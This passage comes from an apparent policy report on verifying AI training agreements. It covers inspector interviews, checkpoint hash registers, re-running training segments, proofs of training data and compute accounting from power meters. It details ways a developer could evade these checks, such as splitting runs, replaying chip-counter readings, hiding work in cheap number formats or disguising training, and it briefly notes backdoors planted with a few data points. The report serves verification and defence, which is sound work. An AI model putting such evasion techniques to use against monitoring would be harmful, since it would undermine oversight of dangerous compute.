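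Inspectors ask about a run's starting point to catch a developer who splits one large run into several small ones. Shavit proposed that each run start from random parameters that the inspectors can regenerate from a known seed (the number from which a computer produces its "random" values), so a run that secretly continued an earlier one would fail the test. But post-training always continues from an existing model, so inspectors have to trace the chain backwards. The file loaded at the start of one job should be identical to the file at the end of another declared job, and if no declared job produced it, a run is missing from the declaration.

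Scher and Thiergart point out that splitting a training run into smaller jobs can also defeat a registry that holds only general information about each job. It therefore helps to ask what ran before and after a given job. A team that split a run would probably have scheduled the parts close together, and an engineer who started all of them might describe them as one piece of work.

Abandoned training runs deserve more attention than developers would naturally give them. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking scientists' training runs in which the scientists experiment freely and register only the runs they want verified. That is sensible for research papers, but under an AI agreement, a run that a company stopped at 80 per cent has still used 80 per cent of the computing and may have produced a very capable model. Inspectors should ask about runs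 that led to no finished product, and people who spent months on a cancelled project probably remember it fairly well.

### Why an outage is a better test than a start date

Inspectors learn very little when employees repeat the start date and the numbers of parameters and tokens, because the declaration already contains them. Employees would find it much harder to rehearse a consistent history of everything that went wrong during the run, because each of them would have seen different parts of it.

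Much goes wrong in large training runs. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, the run had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting the performance of such runs. *LLM360 K2* (2025), an account of training a 65-billion-parameter model on just 480 chips, also reports hardware problems almost every week. A single failed chip forced the team to restart the entire job, and they kept four spare servers to replace broken ones.

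Inspectors can also use these figures to make a rough estimate of how many failures to expect. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports more than 40 interruptions in two weeks when Meta trained an earlier model, OPT-175B, on 992 chips. That is about 2.9 per thousand chips per day, compared with 0.5 unexpected failures for Llama 3. At those rates, a run on 512 chips for 45 days would have between 11 and 66 interruptions. That range is too wide for inspectors to tell whether a company has hidden three interruptions. But if everyone on the team said the run had never stopped, inspectors would have good reason to wonder whether they had worked on it.

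Two engineers can honestly give different counts of how often a run stopped, because one may include planned interruptions. For the same 54 days of Llama 3 training, *MoFa* gives 419 interruptions and the survey gives 466, which includes planned ones such as maintenance. *TrainMover* (2024), which describes a system for keeping runs going through interruptions, also distinguishes planned stops from unexpected crashes. Instead of asking for a total, an inspector would do better to ask about one stop that the engineer remembers well, including what failed, who noticed it, and what the team did next.

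A loss spike is another useful incident to ask about. The loss is a measure of the model's errors, which should fall during training, and a spike is a sudden rise that does not soon reverse. The team may then return to an earlier checkpoint and lose the work done since. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reconstructs such restarts from ordinary logs, giving the start time, end time, and first and last step of each attempt in two large runs. The earlier run, of a 104-billion-parameter model, lost much more progress to restarts than the later one, for which the team had improved its software and saved checkpoints more often. An engineer who worked on both would presumably remember that difference, even without memorising any dates.

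It is also worth asking whether a developer changed the proportions of code, mathematics and ordinary text towards the end of a run, because one of the main technical tests of training data seems to work less well at that stage, as explained below. Someone on the data team would know whether a change took place, and could give the date without revealing the new proportions.

Questions about incidents are a limited test. Software now detects many failures and restarts the job automatically, so an overnight outage may have no human witness. Some incidents also leave no checkpoint. In *L4* (2025), a study of 428 failures in training large language models, 21.3 per cent happened before training had properly begun, so a missing checkpoint does not contradict an engineer who remembers a failed launch. More seriously, a convincing history of the declared run shows only that the run took place. A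 state could let its staff describe that run truthfully while a different team carried out a forbidden one.

### Fixing the record in advance

Inspectors need to know that the company did not rewrite its records after hearing their questions. The usual method starts from checkpoints, which developers already save to recover from failures. Each checkpoint contains the model's parameters, the state of the optimiser (the software that adjusts them), and the random seeds.

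As soon as the software saves a checkpoint, the company sends a cryptographic hash of it (a digital fingerprint) to a register that the inspectors can read. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, but the checkpoint would no longer match it if the company changed even one parameter.

A long run may have thousands of checkpoints, and the company can combine their hashes into one. It hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash, called a Merkle root, is left. To prove that a particular checkpoint was included, the company reveals that checkpoint and the other hashes needed to recompute the root. For a run with 1,024 checkpoints, it needs to reveal only ten hashes, and the other checkpoints stay private.

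*OVIG* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking AI training that someone else has carried out, requires the trainer to register the hashes before anyone chooses which parts of the run to examine. The choice depends on a random number generated only after registration is complete. If the trainer knew the choice earlier, it could train those parts honestly and invent the rest.

Registering hashes forces a company to commit early to one version of events, though that version may be false, because a company can hash a fake checkpoint as easily as a real one. If inspectors interview an engineer in July about a restart in May, the engineer's account has to fit the hashes that the company registered in May, before it knew whom they would interview.

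Software can collect much of this automatically. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype that records signed hashes of the model, data and settings during training and gives the developer a list that outsiders can check. So far the prototype handles only small tasks with tables and images.

### Re-running part of a run

To find out whether the checkpoints are real, inspectors can repeat some of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed the basic method, originally so that a developer could prove that it had done the work of training a model. Applied to an inspection, it has four steps:

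1. The inspectors choose a random segment of the run, between two neighbouring checkpoints, and check both files against the register.
2. They load the first checkpoint on a computer that both sides trust.
3. They train the model on the data that the company says it used, in the same order and with the same settings.
4. They compare the result with the second checkpoint.

Repeating the entire run would also work, but a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers combined (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023, *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*).

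The number of segments inspectors need to check depends on how much of the run is fabricated. If a fraction *s* of the segments is fabricated and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is about 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*. With a tenth of the segments fabricated, 30 checks give a 96 per cent chance. But if the company fabricated only one segment out of 500, 30 checks give a 6 per cent chance.

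Interviews could help a great deal with that second case. An engineer may mention that the team changed the data in the last week of April, or that a run resumed on a different cluster. The inspectors can then re-run the segments around that point as well as a random sample, so they no longer depend entirely on luck. They should keep the random sample because a company could otherwise steer them by telling its staff which incidents to mention.

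#### When an honest re-run does not match

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend slightly on the order of addition. Different types of chips add in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example in which the same calculation produced 0 on one Nvidia chip and 0.0020 on another. Such differences grow over a long training run, so an honest company's checkpoint will usually differ a little from the inspectors' version.

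One solution is to accept small differences. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the two results by the distance that the model moved during the segment:

error = (distance between the re-run result and the declared result) ÷ (average distance moved in the two versions)

If the model moved 100 units and the two results are 2 units apart, the error is 0.02. The parties have to agree beforehand on a limit for this error, high enough to allow for rounding but low enough to catch extra data. If they wait until after the first mismatch, each will argue for whatever limit suits it.

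The other solution is to make every chip round in the same way. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) did this in *OPEN-1B* for a language model with 1.61 billion parameters. Anyone can repeat any step of its main training run on an ordinary computer, and the result should match bit for bit. The team fixed the order of every sum. They also made the order of the training data independent of the number of chips, so that restarting on a smaller cluster would not change the data order. The saved state includes the number of documents already taken from each source. An inspector with such a record could check an engineer's memory of a restart almost to the exact document.

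Making training exactly reproducible slows it down. *Verde* (2025), which uses the same library of reproducible operations, reports an overhead of around 60 per cent on one type of chip. The paper also describes an efficient way to settle disputes. Two parties who have repeated the same training and got different results compare hashes to find the first step on which they disagree, and then the first operation within that step. A referee only has to repeat that operation. Both parties must have done the training, so in an inspection the method would suit a short disputed segment better than a whole run.

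#### What re-running cannot yet establish

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed two unsolved problems with these proofs: making them work for large models, and making them withstand an adversary who uses little compute to forge a substitute for a real run. Work in 2025 and 2026 has made more progress on the first. OPEN-1B is about thirteen times the size of the 124-million-parameter model in Choi and colleagues' main experiments, but frontier models are at least a hundred times bigger than OPEN-1B. OPEN-1B is also completely public. Donaghy and colleagues rely on many volunteers, each checking a few steps, and no frontier company would hand its data and parameters to volunteers.

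Nguyen and colleagues tested whether statistics recorded at each training step, such as the average size of the adjustments to the model, could reveal cheating with less computation than re-running segments of the training. The statistics revealed some kinds of tampering. But when a cheater copied the statistics of a genuine run, none of the statistical detectors they tried could tell the difference, and only re-running segments revealed the fraud. Their models had at most 500,000 parameters, though nothing suggests that forged statistics would be easier to spot in a larger model.

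Re-running the training code can reproduce the declared checkpoint exactly even if no training took place. Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which the "training" code overwrites the parameters with values hidden in the data. They suggest checking that the code has the normal structure of a training program and separately testing its main calculations. An inspector could also ask the engineers who wrote the data-loading code to explain what each part does, since someone who had used it to hide a finished model might struggle to give a plausible explanation.

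### What to ask about data

Questions about data are more sensitive than questions about dates, because companies see their choice of data as a large part of their competitive advantage. The questions listed below are again only examples.

| Question | Records that could confirm or contradict the answer |
|---|---|
| Where did the data come from, and when did your team obtain it? | Lists of datasets with hashes; licences and invoices |
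| What did your filters look for, and how much did they remove? | Filtering code; token counts before and after |
| What happened to the removed material? | Storage logs; tests of whether the model has seen it |
| Which of the data did an AI model write, and which model was it? | The program that generated the data; usage bills; that model's own logs |
| Did the mix of data change during the run, and when? | Settings at each restart; re-runs of the segments before and after |
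| Which reinforcement-learning environments did you use, and who built them? | The history of the code; contractors' invoices; scoring logs |

Inspectors can check several of these answers against each other with simple arithmetic. Suppose the staff say that they collected 1.5 trillion tokens, filtered out 0.6 trillion and added 0.1 trillion written by another model, which leaves 1 trillion. If the run processed 1.2 trillion, it must have repeated some data or used data that nobody mentioned. An engineer on the data team should be able to say which sources the run repeated. Unlike in a nuclear inspector's balance, the totals here can match by accident or by design even when the answers are false, since a company could replace declared text with the same amount of undeclared text.

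Baker and colleagues suggest data tracing for individual passages. Inspectors pick a random sample of passages, and the developer shows where each one came from. The developer might point to the passage's position in a large public dataset, have a supplier confirm the sale, or run the program that generated the text. None of these is conclusive, since someone could have planted material in the public dataset, and a supplier could lie. But each answer gives the inspectors another person to ask, and a supplier may well be in a different country.

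Inspectors should ask separately about training data generated by other models. A developer can train a model on the outputs of a more capable one, giving it abilities that its own training run would not explain. If a company says that a model generated a tenth of its data, inspectors should ask which model and check that somebody has declared it. They might first learn of a secret model by finding that its outputs were used to train another.

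#### Proofs of training data

Choi and colleagues worked out how a developer could prove which data it trained on. The developer first hashes every item in the dataset, combines the hashes with a random number of its own, and hashes the result to get a seed. The seed fixes both the model's initial parameters and the order of the data. Changing a single item would give a completely different order, so a developer can't train on one dataset and afterwards look for an innocuous one that would have produced the same checkpoints.

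The inspectors then test whether the model has really seen the data. Models predict text that they have just trained on slightly better than similar text that they have never seen, and the advantage fades as training continues. Choi and colleagues measure it as follows:

memorisation = (average loss on unseen text) − (loss on the item being tested)

If an item belongs to the ninth segment, its score should jump at the ninth checkpoint. Testing 1 per cent of the data in every segment takes about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training, so the inspectors can check a whole run this way and re-run only the segments that look odd.

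The test catches a developer who joins two training runs to hide what happened in the first part of the second one. The parameters change by an unusually large amount at the join. The model also shows none of the memorization expected from training on the data that the developer claims to have used before the join.

Testing what a model has memorised cannot reveal undeclared data, because inspectors cannot test the model on text they do not have. Choi and colleagues also found signs that memorisation weakens near the end of training, when the adjustments to the model get smaller. Re-running a segment of training can reveal undeclared data. In their experiments, it detected an addition of only 5 per cent from a different source. But inspectors have to pick the right segment, and the method misses a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. That amount may be enough to do harm. Donaghy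 and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off.

Employees' statements about removed material can fill part of this gap. If an employee says that a filter removed a collection of papers on dangerous viruses, the inspectors know which papers to test the model on. A high score at a later checkpoint would suggest that someone had put the papers back, but it would not prove it, because the model might have seen the same passages quoted elsewhere.

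#### Reinforcement-learning environments

These proofs do not cover reinforcement learning, which makes up a large part of post-training. The model produces its own training data by attempting tasks, so nobody can fix the data or its order beforehand. Shavit left the problem open in 2023, and Choi and colleagues state that their method does not apply. Baker and colleagues think inspectors might instead check how the software generates the data, but they have not tested this.

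Interviews matter more for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. A reinforcement-learning environment is software that sets the model tasks and scores its attempts, and the tasks often make its purpose plain. A company that has declared that a model is for medical research will have trouble explaining an environment that rewards breaking into computer networks. An inspector could ask an engineer, "Which environments did the model train in during June? For each, what was the task, who wrote it, and when did you add it?" The engineer could answer without revealing how the software computes the score, which may be the more valuable secret.

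Asking who built an environment can also lead inspectors to new witnesses. If a company paid outside specialists to write tasks, those specialists know what it ordered, have invoices for the work, and may work outside the inspected state. They may not know whether the company used the tasks, so inspectors would still need the scoring logs.

### Two engineers and a checkpoint

In a hypothetical case, a company declares a training run on 512 H100 chips that began at midnight on 1 April. The run completes 300 steps an hour and saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or every 3 hours and 20 minutes. In July, inspectors ask two engineers, separately, about the worst interruption each remembers.

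The on-call engineer says a server failed on the night of 9 May. She replaced it, and the run resumed from the latest checkpoint about two hours later. The engineer in charge of data remembers a loss spike around 11 May, after which the team rolled the run back a day or two and skipped some data.

According to the company's files, the software saved step 260,000 at 22:00 on 9 May. The next file by date is step 254,000, saved at 09:20 on 11 May. If the run took 3 hours and 20 minutes to go from step 253,000 to step 254,000, it resumed at about 06:00 that day, which leaves a 32-hour gap in the files. If the run stopped only once, the on-call engineer is wrong about the checkpoint. If it stopped again later, she may be right, but the files have no record of the training that followed her repair. The data engineer's account fits the return to step 253,000, because 7,000 steps are a little under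 a day of training, but he hasn't explained the gap either.

| Possible explanation | What else the inspectors should find |
|---|---|
| Innocent: there were two incidents. The run resumed after the server failure, the loss spiked on 10 May, and the team deleted the spoiled checkpoints | Hashes of up to six deleted checkpoints in the register; a record of the loss that shows the spike |
| Innocent: the repair took much longer than the on-call engineer knew, because her shift had ended, and the data engineer is thinking of the same stop | Repair tickets for 10 May; idle chips |
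| Suspicious: the company used the chips for an undeclared job | Busy chips, but no hashes; colleagues who remember other work |
| Suspicious: the company replaced the model with one that it had trained elsewhere | A re-run from step 253,000 that does not lead to step 254,000; little memory of data from early in the run |
| Suspicious: the company put undeclared data in place of the data it skipped | A re-run that fails even when the inspectors leave out the skipped data |

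The undeclared job would be serious because 512 chips could perform about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in 32 hours, which is above the level at which MIRI's draft treaty requires a declaration.

The inspectors might begin by asking the on-call engineer, "Who took over from you?" and the data engineer, "Who decided to go back?" Neither question suggests an answer. They could then re-run the training from step 253,000, but they would first need a list of the skipped data, because a re-run with the original data would fail even if the company were innocent. If the re-run succeeds without the skipped data, they can largely dismiss the last two explanations for that segment, but they learn nothing about what the chips did on 10 May.

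The inspectors need the register or the chip logs for that. If the company registered each hash as soon as it saved the checkpoint, six hashes dated 10 May would strongly support the story of two incidents. If it registered hashes only once a month, it could have honestly left out the deleted ones, and the register would look much the same under the first and third explanations. The inspectors could still repeat the run from step 260,000 with the original data to see whether the loss spikes where the data engineer says it did. This could take up to 20 hours on a cluster as large as the company's. A spike at the right step would be good evidence that he was telling the truth, though the company might have discovered the same spike on other chips. If there were no spike, the inspectors would have to consider that a faulty chip had caused the original one, and ask to see the repair ticket.

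## Questions about computing power, checked against chip logs and power records

Researchers can describe the training run they worked on, but they often don't know what the rest of the cluster was doing, so inspectors also need to talk to the staff who keep it running. Cluster managers divide the chips among projects, and administrators look after the scheduler, the software that decides which job runs next and on which chips. Facility engineers supply power and cooling, and finance staff pay the bills. Inspectors use their answers for compute accounting, the search for unexplained capacity. The most convenient unit is the chip-hour, one chip in use for one hour. Baker and colleagues point out that it is the industry's standard billing unit, so companies already have a reason to count it.

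### From a model's size to an electricity bill

Three formulas connect what researchers know about a model with what facility engineers know about a building:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

time = FLOP ÷ (chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

energy = chips × power per chip × time

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the software multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which makes two operations. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust the parameters. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*), so it adds another four. The formula holds for a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of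 its parameters for each token, so inspectors should ask for the number used per token instead of the total.

Questions about utilisation cause the most trouble. Baker and colleagues give a range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software, with about 50 per cent common in training. The word also has several meanings. A cluster manager who answers "95 per cent" may mean that 95 per cent of the chips had a job assigned to them. A monitoring tool may give the same figure because the chips were doing something 95 per cent of the time. Neither figure measures how fast the chips worked, so a run could score 95 per cent on both while running at only 40 per cent of peak speed. Interviewers should therefore avoid the word or define it in the question.

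The share of peak speed, or utilisation, can also be calculated in two ways. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recomputes them later. Baker and colleagues distinguish model FLOP, which exclude the repeated operations, from hardware FLOP, which include them. If the software repeats the whole forward pass, it performs eight operations for every six in the formula, so a run with 40 per cent utilisation in model FLOP would have 53 per cent in hardware FLOP.

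Some companies already have employees who make these calculations. An annex to the European Commission (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models explains how to estimate training compute, either from the hardware or from the model's architecture. Developers must keep records of their method, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Inspectors could ask whoever made the estimate to work it out both ways. The guidelines permit an error of 30 per cent, according to PPC Land's *commission releases ai act guidelines and meta wont sign code of practice*. That is far too loose for arms control, because on a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP it amounts to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifteen times the largest run that MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

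### Whom to ask, and what

These questions are again only examples.

| Whom to ask | Question | Records to compare with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster manager | How did you divide the chips among projects each month? | Budget requests; the scheduler's quotas |
| Cluster manager | How many chips were idle, broken or held as spares, and where were they? | Repair tickets; a count of the racks |
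| Scheduler administrator | Who can move a job up the queue or start one outside it, and when did someone last do so? | Lists of privileged accounts; logs of manual changes |
| Performance engineer | How long did one training step take, and what share of peak speed was that? | The times at which the software saved checkpoints |
| Facility engineer | What does each meter supply, and can any power bypass it? | Wiring diagrams; fuel bills for generators |
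| Facility engineer | When did you shut down part of the site for maintenance? | Work orders; dips in the power record |
| Finance staff | From whom do you rent chips, to whom do you rent them out, and for how many chip-hours? | Invoices; the other company's accounts |

Inspectors ask about the queue because a secret project may need someone to bend the queue's rules. Ordinary users of the cluster can help check the answer. Suppose the scheduler's log shows 2,000 chips idle for three weeks in June, but a researcher who asked for 500 chips during those weeks was told that none were free. Her complaint contradicts the log, even though she knows nothing about a secret project. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the manager holding the chips for a run that started late. Inspectors would then ask which run it was.

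A company could plausibly explain missing computing power by reporting broken chips, since every large cluster has some. But if it reports 800 broken chips, it should also have technicians who spent much of the quarter repairing them and a supplier that sent the parts. Similarly, if a hall was closed for two weeks for maintenance, the engineers who closed it will remember why, and its power use should have fallen.

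Inspectors who visit only a developer's own buildings can easily miss the computing capacity it rents. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at two of SpaceX's data centres, with a lower fee in the first two months while the capacity was growing. An arrangement of this size appears in the supplier's accounts, which the customer cannot edit. But the invoices are in dollars, so inspectors would have to ask what a chip-hour cost and whether the customer used all the capacity it paid for.

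*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) would have cloud providers report each customer's total FLOP to the US export-control agency twice a year. Providers would calculate the total by multiplying peak speed by utilisation, active seconds and the number of chips, using an assumed utilisation if they could not measure it. A customer could split its work among several providers to stay below a threshold, so the providers would also have to share information. A cruder remedy would be to interview the customer's finance staff, who could list every supplier they had paid. Inspectors could then ask each supplier for its own figures.

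### What each record shows, and who controls it

| Record | What it shows | Who normally controls it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counters | How busy and hot each chip is, and how much power it draws | The operator's software | The operator can invent readings or replay old ones |
| Scheduler log | Which account ran which job, on which chips and when | The operator's administrators | Job names may be false, and jobs started outside the scheduler are missing |
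| Network records | How much data moves between chips, buildings and the outside world | The operator, unless the verifier attaches its own devices | Encryption hides the content, and a job can send dummy data |
| Power meter | How much energy a chip, rack or building used over time | The operator, the electricity company or the verifier | Different kinds of work can use the same energy; batteries and unmetered supplies distort the reading |

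Cloud providers already collect monitoring data for billing, service optimisation and fraud detection, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this data covers the core indicators a regulator would want. But the records are only as reliable as the company that keeps them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn that an operator could save the counter readings from a permitted job and replay them while running a forbidden one. Inspectors should therefore treat chip counters and scheduler logs much as they treat the manager's own account, as statements by the inspected party that they can compare with other evidence. As with checkpoint hashes, they should obtain the logs before the interviews.

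Network records could reveal how the chips worked together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists the likely signs of frontier training as a large number of chips, steady use near peak speed, and communication patterns that reflect how the developer has spread the model across the chips. Inspectors could measure these at the chips or at network switches. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) deals with data entering and leaving the cluster. If every transfer were fingerprinted as it happened, inspectors could compare the fingerprints with the declared jobs.

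These tools are at an early stage. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on a basic design. The prover would declare its workloads, and the verifier would check them using devices added outside the chips and a secure cluster that could send out very little data. Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of people and money, so for the first few years inspectors would probably have to rely on the operator's own network records.

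Electricity is easier to measure independently. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard meters may be enough for a whole data centre, though measuring each chip precisely could require thousands of devices between the chips and their power supplies. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. China already has a broadly similar domestic system. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes quarterly reports by operators, random inspections of at least a tenth of machine rooms, and checks of electricity and traffic meters by provincial authorities. A Chinese facility engineer may well have shown an official the meters before. The operators' reports give theoretical peak capacity, which helps establish how much computing power a region has but shows little about how it is used.

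### A worked ledger

Take an agreement that permits a particular training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, fifty times MIRI's proposed limit. The developer declares a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 20.8 trillion tokens, and 6 × 4 × 10^11 × 2.08 × 10^13 does come to 5 × 10^25. It used 16,000 H100 chips with a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second each, at 40 per cent utilisation. Each chip drew 1.2 kilowatts on average, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. The other two formulas give:

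time = 5 × 10^25 ÷ (16,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 7.9 million seconds, or 91 days

energy = 16,000 × 1.2 kilowatts × 2,190 hours ≈ 42 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

The meter recorded 50 GWh over those 91 days, which leaves about 8 GWh unexplained. At the declared run's efficiency, that energy could have powered roughly 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

A hidden job needs chips as well as electricity. The declared run is supposed to have kept all 16,000 chips busy for the whole period, so a second job that used 8 GWh would have needed about 3,000 more. Inspectors can look for these extra chips. If there are none, the likelier explanation is that each declared chip drew more than 1.2 kilowatts. An average of 1.43 kilowatts would account for the entire reading.

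Interviews with the facility engineers could narrow the gap further. The table gives invented answers, each of which would account for some of the unexplained energy if the records confirmed it.

| Answer | How inspectors could check it | Energy explained | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the interviews) | | | 7.9 GWh |
| The same meter supplies offices and storage servers that draw 1 megawatt | Wiring diagram; a temporary meter on that circuit | 2.2 GWh | 5.7 GWh |
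| A hot summer raised the average to 1.3 kilowatts per chip | Weather records; power use of the cooling plant | 3.5 GWh | 2.2 GWh |
| The site had 800 more chips as spares, idling at 0.3 kilowatts each | A count of the racks; repair tickets | 0.5 GWh | 1.7 GWh |

The remaining 1.7 GWh corresponds to 2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the original gap but still twice the size of the largest run that MIRI would allow. The last answer is also worth checking, because if the 800 spares had been working at full power instead of idling, they would have used another 1.6 GWh, nearly all of the remainder, and could have performed 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could ask the technicians who replaced failed servers how they chose a spare and whether they ever found one already running.

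#### When the meter reading matches

Now assume that the meter reading is exactly 42 GWh. The ledger balances, and inspectors might be tempted to stop there. But the developer may have understated its utilisation. At 50 per cent, the same chips could have performed 6.25 × 10^25 FLOP in the same 91 days, or 1.25 × 10^25 more than declared. That is a larger hidden run than the 8 GWh discrepancy would have allowed. (Busier chips tend to draw more power, so the reading might rise a little, but an operator has ways to offset this.)

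At 50 per cent utilisation, the declared run would have needed only 73 days, which leaves 18 days to explain. Some of the more useful questions are therefore when the run ended, what the team did next, and how long each training step took. If each step processed 16 million tokens, it took about six seconds at 40 per cent utilisation and a little under five at 50 per cent. Engineers who watched the run for three months will probably remember the step time, because they would have been trying to shorten it.

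A careful cheat could get around the end date by alternating five seconds of declared work with one second of hidden work. The checkpoint times would then fit 40 per cent. An inspector could ask the performance engineer for the best speed the team ever reached, and why the team did not sustain it. The company could also repeat a short stretch of the run while inspectors timed it, although it could deliberately run the software slowly.

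The 50 per cent figure also has a possible innocent explanation. If the chips ran at 50 per cent of peak speed but a fifth of their operations were repeats, the useful work would come to exactly the declared 5 × 10^25 FLOP. An interviewer who asks only "What was your utilisation?" could hear 40 per cent from one honest engineer and 50 per cent from another. Asking whether the software recomputed intermediate results, and how many, would resolve the difference without requiring the engineers to reveal anything very secret.

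### Three ways to balance the account

Baker and colleagues describe three methods of compute accounting. In the first, inspectors count the chip-hours that the cluster used and assume that the developer ran its declared work very efficiently. This stops a developer from hiding work behind a false claim of inefficiency, but it can also put honest, inefficient developers under suspicion. If inspectors assumed 50 per cent efficiency in the example, the declared run would explain 28 million of the 35 million chip-hours, and a company that really achieved 40 per cent could not account for the other 7 million. Baker and colleagues suggest using a realistic estimate instead of an extreme one, or helping the developer to reach the assumed efficiency.

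The second method estimates the number of hardware operations from power use and other measurements, then limits how many repeated operations a developer may claim. Forbidding repeats would simplify the arithmetic but make training substantially less efficient. In the third method, inspectors check that every chip-hour has the pattern of power use or data traffic that a verified job should produce.

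Developers could also make their declared computing add up by including work they never did. Baker and colleagues mention declaring the same job several times, or submitting code padded with pointless calculations that the chips never performed. They consider the padded code harder to detect. Interviews may help somewhat. If a company says it used 3 million chip-hours to repeat an evaluation, somebody must have asked for the results and read them, and inspectors can ask who that was.

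#### How much a power meter leaves open

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much computing an operator could hide from inspectors who rely on total energy. They measured an A100, an older Nvidia chip, and found that the energy per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule. Most of the difference came from the number format, because arithmetic with 8-bit integers uses far less energy than arithmetic with 32-bit floating-point numbers. The values of the numbers changed the energy by a further factor of nearly two.

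An operator can exploit this by running the declared work on numbers that need little energy, while inspectors have to allow for numbers that need a lot. It spends the difference on hidden work in a cheap format. Two limits apply, and the smaller one decides how much it can hide:

energy limit = (spare energy in the declared work + spare energy in the idle power) ÷ energy per hidden operation

capacity limit = machine time that the declared work leaves free × speed of the hidden work

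The result depends heavily on what else inspectors know. The table gives the upper bound on hidden work as a share of the most work the chip could have done in the declared format. The bound can exceed 1 because the hidden work may use a faster format. Each row also includes the knowledge or assumptions of the rows above it.

| What inspectors know or assume | Upper bound on hidden work |
|---|---|
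| The total energy and the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from repeating it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| The hidden work costs at least as much as the realistic model calculations that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its idle power stayed within a narrower range | 0.059 |

These are worst cases, and real schedules may never reach them. But Kimpson and colleagues also built pairs of honest and cheating runs that used the same energy, and in the best pair the cheating run hid work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity.

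The second row depends on the clock speed, which affects the energy per operation but which a power meter does not record. If inspectors don't know it, they gain almost nothing by repeating the declared work, and the bound stays near 1. Inspectors do not yet have a way to measure it in the field. They could ask who sets the chips' clock speeds and power limits, whether anyone changed them during the run, and which number format each job used. The answers would be weaker evidence than a measurement, but they would commit the operator to an account that is consistent with only some readings.

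The figures come from single A100s, and Kimpson and colleagues give none for a whole facility. Only as an indication of scale, the cluster in the worked ledger could have performed 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP in 91 days at full speed, and 0.059 of that is about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. Even on the most favourable assumptions, a check of total energy could miss several runs of the size MIRI wants to ban.

### Telling training from other work

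A ledger measures how much work the chips did. Inspectors may also want to know what kind of work it was, for instance if an operator says a cluster only answers users' questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that no published study gave a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Several studies have since given one.

During a large training run, power draw rises and falls about once a second, because thousands of chips compute together and then draw less power while they exchange results. On a single chip, the clearest sign of training is a short dip in power whenever the optimiser adjusts the parameters.

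Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings that Nvidia chips provide once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their method works against a dishonest operator only if the hardware prevents the operator from altering the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided that problem with a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of seventeen language models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work, and then 680 more in which they disguised training as everyday use. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. The disguise hardest to detect was training a small add-on to the model in brief bursts between ordinary answers.

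Both studies taught a classifier with examples of training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded the permitted work on an H200 and flagged anything that departed from it, so inspectors would not have to guess how an operator might cheat. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed software that follows the once-a-second rhythm in a whole data centre's power use, even when the rhythm speeds up and slows down. They tested it on simulated power readings because they had no measurements from a real facility.

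| Study | Source of the readings | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters in nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy across all the runs, with 3% false alarms | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one H200 | 97% accuracy in separating training, everyday use and non-AI work | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
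| Kimpson | Probe on one H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second recordings detected |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated meter for a data centre | At least 96% of training detected, with 1% false alarms | Best disguise hid 73% of five-minute periods, but 87% of such runs detected within a day |

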